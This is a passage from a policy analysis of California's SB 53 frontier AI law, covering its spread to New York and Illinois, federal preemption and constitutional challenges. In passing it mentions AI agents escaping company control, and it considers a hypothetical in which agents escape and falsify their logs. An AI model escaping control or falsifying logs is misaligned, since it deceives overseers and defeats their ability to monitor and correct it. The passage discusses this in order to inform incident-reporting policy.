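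Opponents also fear that modest rules will become burdensome. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reports OpenAI's warning that California could create the "CEQA of AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) is a 1970 law that seemed to require only that builders avoid harming the environment. In Albergotti's account, it led to long legal battles that have made it hard for the state to build much, including housing.

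CEQA is a fair example of how a simple requirement can become a serious obstacle. But many of its delays come from lawsuits by residents and campaign groups, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The November plan is somewhat closer to CEQA, because a court could stop a company from developing a model until the company proved compliance. Legislators could reduce the risk of long delays by continuing to let only the state bring such cases and by setting short deadlines for courts to decide them.

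There is little evidence on how much binding rules would burden AI companies. According to Albergotti, Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise what it and other AI companies already did, which suggests that the leading laboratories can comply easily. But that is weak evidence about the burden of mandatory testing, which could delay every release if there were too few evaluators.

Reason also says its argument would fail if companies filed quarterly summaries that satisfied the law without improving anyone's understanding of the risks, and it worries that they will. If SB 53 produces only "routine filings and formal checklists", Reason expects legislators to turn to heavier regulation.

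### Rivals or stages of one plan

Much of the November plan follows from what Singer and colleagues say California still needs. Licensed evaluators would strengthen the system for assessing models, 48-hour reports would give the state fuller information about incidents, and the quarterly figures and the cap are a response to recursive self-improvement. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters he was encouraged to see the plan advance the discussion of independent evaluation.

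The two approaches conflict over who decides what is safe enough. Under SB 53 each company decides, while under the November plan the state sets a minimum that companies must meet. Singer and colleagues may accept such a minimum eventually, but their warning about entrenching ineffective policies is a reason to be careful about setting one now.

The plan's parts also depend on one another. Evaluators can't test a model against state standards until the state has written them, and the state can't require testing at every laboratory until it has licensed enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, calling its list of obligations "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

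A sensible order would depend on how much evidence each measure needs and how easily the state could reverse it:

| Measure | Is there enough evidence to adopt it now? | How easily could the state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, broader incident reports | Yes; the reports would themselves supply evidence | Easily |
| Quarterly figures on computing use | Yes, for the same reason | Easily |
| Tested shutdown plans and emergency orders | Mostly; companies have already lost control of agents | Officials can lift an order, though the company may lose money |
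| Independent testing | Enough to begin, but good tests are still scarce | Harder once an auditing industry depends on it |
| Detailed state standards | Only for some risks, such as weak containment during hacking tests | Harder once companies and auditors have built their work around them |
| A cap on AI-run research | Not enough to choose a percentage | Officials can raise it, but lost research time is gone |

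The evidence dilemma is therefore a reason to start with a few basic standards and review them often, but a poor reason to delay reporting duties or shutdown plans. The cap is the hardest case because the evidence for it is incomplete and acting too late could do the most harm.

### Findings that should change minds

Cal OES's first annual report, due on 1 January, could test both positions. If it shows that developers reported no critical safety incidents in 2026, supporters of a narrow law would have to explain how a system for gathering evidence missed the year's best-known accidents. They could reasonably blame the definition of an incident, but changing that definition would mean accepting one of the November recommendations.

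Supporters of urgent action should reconsider if the existing law proves more effective than it now appears. For example, officials might read an internal-use summary and question a company about a weak safeguard, and the company might then fix it before anyone is harmed. Several such cases would suggest that disclosure can reduce risk without mandatory standards. Evidence that AI's contribution to research had levelled off for a year would also weaken the case for an early cap.

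The internal-use summaries are confidential, so the Legislature may have to vote on the next law without knowing whether the most relevant part of the current one has worked. It could ask Cal OES now for an anonymized count of the summaries that contained measurements and of those that led officials to ask questions.

### What happens next in Sacramento

None of the recommendations is law. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he was concerned the next administration would take five or six months longer.

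The calendar makes his deadline unrealistic. The new Legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December to organise itself, then breaks until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra takes office as governor. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), thinks a special session before then is unlikely. Unfinished bills from the last Legislature have expired, so supporters have to start again.

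Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he did not name the lawmakers. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also plans an executive order in the week of 7 December that would let agencies start preparing for the laws before they pass.

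Becerra has called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI-run research. The testing requirement looks politically safer. In a Carnegie survey cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), about three in four Californians said in the spring that government should require testing of advanced AI.

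How legislators pass a bill will largely determine when it takes effect. CalMatters reports that Newsom prefers a special session because the law could then take effect immediately. But Wiblin says a law passed by a simple majority in a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. The dates below assume that legislators finish their work on 28 February 2027 and that the governor signs the bill the same day.

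| Route | Votes needed in each house | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill in the regular session | Simple majority | 1 January 2028 |
| Bill in a special session | Simple majority | Around the end of May 2027 |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds | 28 February 2027 |

Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so an urgency bill is possible, but a few defections could defeat it or force supporters to weaken it. An ordinary bill would miss Wiblin's nine-month limit by about four months. Even the special session might be too slow for the cap. If the law took effect at the end of May, the first full quarter of computing figures would cover July to September, and officials might not see them until October 2027.

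## Whether California's choices spread to other governments

Singer and colleagues think the questions California faces in applying SB 53 "matter not just in California but also around the world". They point out that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and they hope its results will help the federal government write better policy.

Other states could copy the text of California's law, companies could adopt the same practices everywhere, Congress could learn from the results, and foreign governments could borrow answers to questions they also face. Most of the evidence of wider influence concerns the statute itself, but the Carnegie report is mostly about how to apply it.

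### How New York came to use California's wording

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed after the state legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to CSIS, an earlier version would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026.

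The amendments replaced the original text. The new version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost the same words as California's law. New York's law therefore has some of the same oddities, such as not treating the theft of a model's weights as an incident in itself.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It uses the same definitions. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats the three laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits and who is in charge.

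| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same | Same |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has happened, or from having reasonable grounds to believe so | 72 hours from having reasonable grounds to believe so |
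| Incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Body that receives reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

### What the other states changed

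New York's and California's framework requirements cover the same topics, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls them identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but New York adds the words "in detail". A company that wrote "we decide case by case whether to hire outside testers" might satisfy California's requirements but would find that sentence harder to defend in New York.

New York also closed several gaps in California's law. A company needs the new office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to notify Cal OES. The office can pass those summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. If a company follows a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, it still has to send New York a copy of each report. Large developers must pay for the office's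 work, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

New York and Illinois also define more clearly when the reporting deadline starts. Their 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, while California does not define the "discovery" that starts its deadline. In all three states, a company that never checks its logs still gets more time to report than one that does.

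New York's law is weaker in one respect. CSIS notes that legislators removed its whistleblower protections, and calls this a missed opportunity.

Illinois made the largest addition to California's rules. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance and does not have to test the models, so Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) overstates the requirement when it describes these as safety audits of frontier models.

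### Why the text spread

The shared wording is strong evidence that New York and Illinois copied California, but it doesn't show that they thought California's rules were the best. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that Illinois lawmakers modelled their bill on California's and New York's at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a "de facto" national standard. OpenAI has endorsed this approach under the name "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

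Companies had reason to like SB 53's text because they already had to comply with it and it was milder than the alternatives. New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). CSIS suggests there was a "lock-in effect" in which others moved quickly towards California's less controversial bill once the state had settled on it. If so, California's example led some states to pass frontier AI laws they might not otherwise have passed, and led New York to adopt a weaker law than its legislature had wanted.

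Similar bills have also failed. Utah's HB 286 had the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and 15-day deadline as SB 53, along with rules to protect children from chatbots. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

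### Copying the law before anyone had applied it

New York finished its amendments in March 2026, and Illinois passed its bill before the end of June. California's agencies had hardly begun to make the choices that Singer and colleagues discuss, so the other states copied the text of California's law before anyone had seen its results.

They also departed from California on some of the questions that the Carnegie report calls important, including how detailed a framework should be. California may now follow them on incident reporting. The Governor's panel proposed a 48-hour deadline in November, which is much closer to their 72 hours than to California's 15 days.

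California's way of applying its law could still spread from 2027, when the other two laws take effect. For example, Cal OES has said that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a report. New York's law has the same deception clause, so if a developer's agents escaped and falsified their logs in February 2027, the company's lawyers could cite Cal OES's view as a reason not to report the incident in New York either.

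New York's office would be free to disagree, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes its rulemaking authority as broad, whereas Cal OES has very little. If New York issued a rule that falsified logs alone require a report, companies would have to report such cases there within 72 hours, and would then find it awkward to tell California that nothing reportable had happened. On this question, New York's choices may spread more than California's.

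The Carnegie claim would gain support if New York adopted Cal OES's reporting form, which would be easy because both statutes require the same four facts. It would also gain support if Illinois changed its definition of a frontier model after California's Department of Technology recommended a new one. Neither has happened yet.

### One practice for every market

A law can spread even if no other government adopts it. When a company finds it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to operate differently in each market, the strictest large market in effect sets the standard. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the European case the "Brussels effect".

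In June 2026, GovAI's researchers collected evidence relevant to this question for *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. For Meta, the figures were about 26 and 15 percent. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays or non-releases mainly to regulation.

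Companies are therefore willing to treat markets differently when a local law is troublesome enough, although they usually don't. These laws were mostly about data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, but the act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study and nobody could yet enforce them. The companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market in the first five months of 2026.

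The study measured where and when companies released their models, but a company could release the same model everywhere on the same day and still do more safety paperwork for one government than for another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a disagreement about how easily companies can vary their compliance between markets. One side argues that a company can easily sell one model worldwide and supply full documentation only where the law requires it. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market.

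Both arguments fit parts of SB 53. If a company tests whether a model can help with biological weapons and strengthens its safeguards as a result, users in Brazil get the same safeguards as users in Los Angeles. Anyone can also read the framework on the company's website. But incident reports and internal-use summaries go to Cal OES in confidence, and a company can easily send them to nobody else. The law's legal force doesn't spread either, because only California's Attorney General can seek its penalty, even if a Brazilian customer notices that a company has broken its framework.

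It is also hard to credit California with practices that companies had already adopted. Twenty of them signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and New York's legislature found that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". SB 53 probably contributed by making those practices harder to abandon. That would be valuable, but it would be visible only if a company wanted to drop its framework and kept it because of the law.

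### What Congress has borrowed

Federal lawmakers have paid attention to the states. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. CSIS finds that the draft's section on frontier AI relies on the same core measures as the state laws. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest set of federal AI rules proposed so far.

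These bills show that Congress borrowed from the design of the state laws, but California had published no results for it to learn from. That could change slowly as states publish their first annual incident reports, which are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

California, New York and Illinois define an incident the same way but have different reporting rules. The effects of those rules will be hard to compare, because the states will mostly be regulating the same companies. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has caused a reportable incident. It must tell New York and Illinois by 4 March. It could wait until 16 March to tell California, but since the report is already written, it will probably send it at once. Cal OES would then get prompt reports because of the other states' deadlines, and a federal lawmaker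 could wrongly conclude that California's 15-day rule was strict enough.

Illinois's audits will be easier to learn from because companies must publish them. Congress could compare an auditor's findings with what the same company told California about its framework. This would test SB 53 better than most of the evidence SB 53 itself produces.

### Other countries

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, 15 months before Newsom signed SB 53. CSIS finds that the EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. California's computing threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark.

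CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on several sets of rules at once, and it doubts that any government simply exported its rules. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047 and later chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead work on the code's transparency rules and co-wrote the California expert report that led to SB 53. Some American legislators have also drawn on European rules. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have let developers qualify for liability protection by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements.

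The best evidence on what other countries lack is an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues of 20 "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but influence how companies sell and use AI. The sample includes the EU, the UK, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. They looked for four parts of a working duty to report serious incidents: someone to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

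Ten of the 20 have no such duty of their own. Across the sample, the researchers found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are European, and the third covers the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires companies that provide AI models to report serious incidents.

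South Korea's AI law sets a computing threshold for models and places binding obligations on providers, but it creates no channel for reporting incidents. Only voluntary guidelines for financial companies call for incident reports. A draft notice under the law may partly fill this gap.

SB 53 has all four parts for large developers, so it could be a useful model for a country like South Korea. Schwab and colleagues give no example of a government that has borrowed from it, but that is weak evidence that none has, because they excluded American laws and were not looking for California's influence. They did use SB 53's computing threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer.

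Copying the law's text would also achieve less abroad. California can sue companies that have their headquarters and staff in the state, and their employees can take concerns to California's Attorney General. If Kenya passed the same law, it could struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no office there. It also could not rely on California for information, because SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies that can receive incident reports. New York's office can send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

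Singer and colleagues also make the more modest claim that other governments will face similar questions even if they don't adopt California's approach. This is surely right, because a government that wants to know whether a model is safe before its hospitals use it has to decide whose tests to trust. It would have to decide this even without SB 53, so the claim is a good reason for foreign officials to read the Carnegie report, but it isn't evidence that California has influenced them.

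### Why a president can't cancel a state law

President Trump opposes the spread of state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the Attorney General to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging them. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

The order did not repeal SB 53 or any other state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Federal law here means the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies write under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is mainly an instruction to the president's own officials. It can override a state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and neither has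 given him a general power to cancel state AI laws.

The task force must therefore persuade a judge that a state law already conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. That is difficult with SB 53 as long as Congress has passed no law on frontier AI.

The Federal Trade Commission tried another approach in July 2026, proposing a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where that law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts can reject that interpretation. The theory also seems a poor fit for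 SB 53. The commission's main statute forbids deceptive business practices and SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can easily obey both.

But federal pressure can work without a legal victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. A letter may have been enough in Utah. The order is probably more dangerous to bills in small states than to a law already in force in California, which can afford a long court case.

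### What Congress could override

Congress can preempt state AI laws but has not yet done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it, warning that the technology industry would use the provision in court to get state measures struck down.

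Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic conceded the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" means obligations that states adopt later, SB 53 might remain in force as it stands, but California could not enact most of the stronger rules that Newsom's panel recommended. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules that protect the public more than the federal law does.

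A hypothetical federal law shows how much this change matters. It would require companies to report incidents within seven days but would not require audits.

| State rule | If federal law replaces state rules | If federal law is a floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline | Seven days | Seven days |
| New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline | Seven days | 72 hours |
| Illinois's yearly audits | None | Audits continue |

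A federal floor creates disputes because a state law can be stricter in one way and looser in another. If a state required reports within 72 hours but only after an injury, and the federal law allowed seven days but included near misses, lawyers could argue over which was more protective. Trahan's office has not released the full text, so it is unclear who would decide.

The November elections make a federal law that overrides state rules less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To reach the two-thirds needed to overturn a veto, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A federal law that only set minimum requirements would not provide one, because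 states could keep stricter rules. If Democrats and Trump don't reach a compromise, the state laws stay in force.

### Challenges under the Constitution

A company could also ask a court to strike down SB 53 without relying on any federal AI law, for example by arguing that California is regulating business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were outside California. That decision makes the argument harder to win, especially since SB 53 applies equally to companies inside and outside the state.

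A free speech argument looks stronger. States can usually make companies disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. The court thought the state was probably forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could object in the same way to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that a framework describes the company's own safety procedures, and that a list of tests is closer to fact than opinion.

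If a court struck down SB 53's publication duties, the New York and Illinois laws would also be at risk, because their duties are nearly identical. Each state is under a different federal appeals court, so a ruling against California would not bind the other two unless it came from the Supreme Court. But it would give companies a tested argument to use against the other two laws.

### Whether SB 53 should be the national standard

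The usual argument for a national standard is that companies can't cope with 50 sets of rules. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

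The patchwork problem may be serious for AI rules in general, since states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by the association's count. It is much less serious for frontier AI, because only three states have laws on it. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), by Phillips-Robins and Singer, calls the differences between the first two laws minor but meaningful. A developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois's audits cost more, but a company needs only one each year.

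A better argument for adopting SB 53 nationally is that it would cover states with no frontier AI law, at little extra cost to companies that already comply. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS thinks Congress could save time by building on measures that have survived scrutiny in several states. A federal agency could also compare companies' reports with classified intelligence about weapons programmes and foreign hackers, which Cal OES mostly can't see.

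The objection to copying SB 53 is that it is too weak. CSIS itself says the measures that most governments accept are a minimum common denominator. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law gives nobody the power to respond to an emergency. If a federal agency learned from a company's report that a catastrophe was about to happen, a copy of SB 53 would not let the agency order the company to do anything.

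Federal officials already restrict frontier models without a disclosure law. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases "based on unspecified criteria". In June 2026 the administration used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. A disclosure law would reveal more about the companies, but not how officials make these decisions. A national standard would need to specify when the government may block a model and what evidence officials must have.

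Most of these objections would be decisive only if SB 53 became the most that any state could require. If it became a national minimum, it would bring basic disclosure to the whole country while New York kept its faster reports and California added emergency powers. Differences between states would still be a real burden for companies, but a small one as long as the laws share their definitions. If Congress instead replaced the state rules in 2027, Illinois's audit requirement would end before the first audit began, and no government could learn whether the audits worked.
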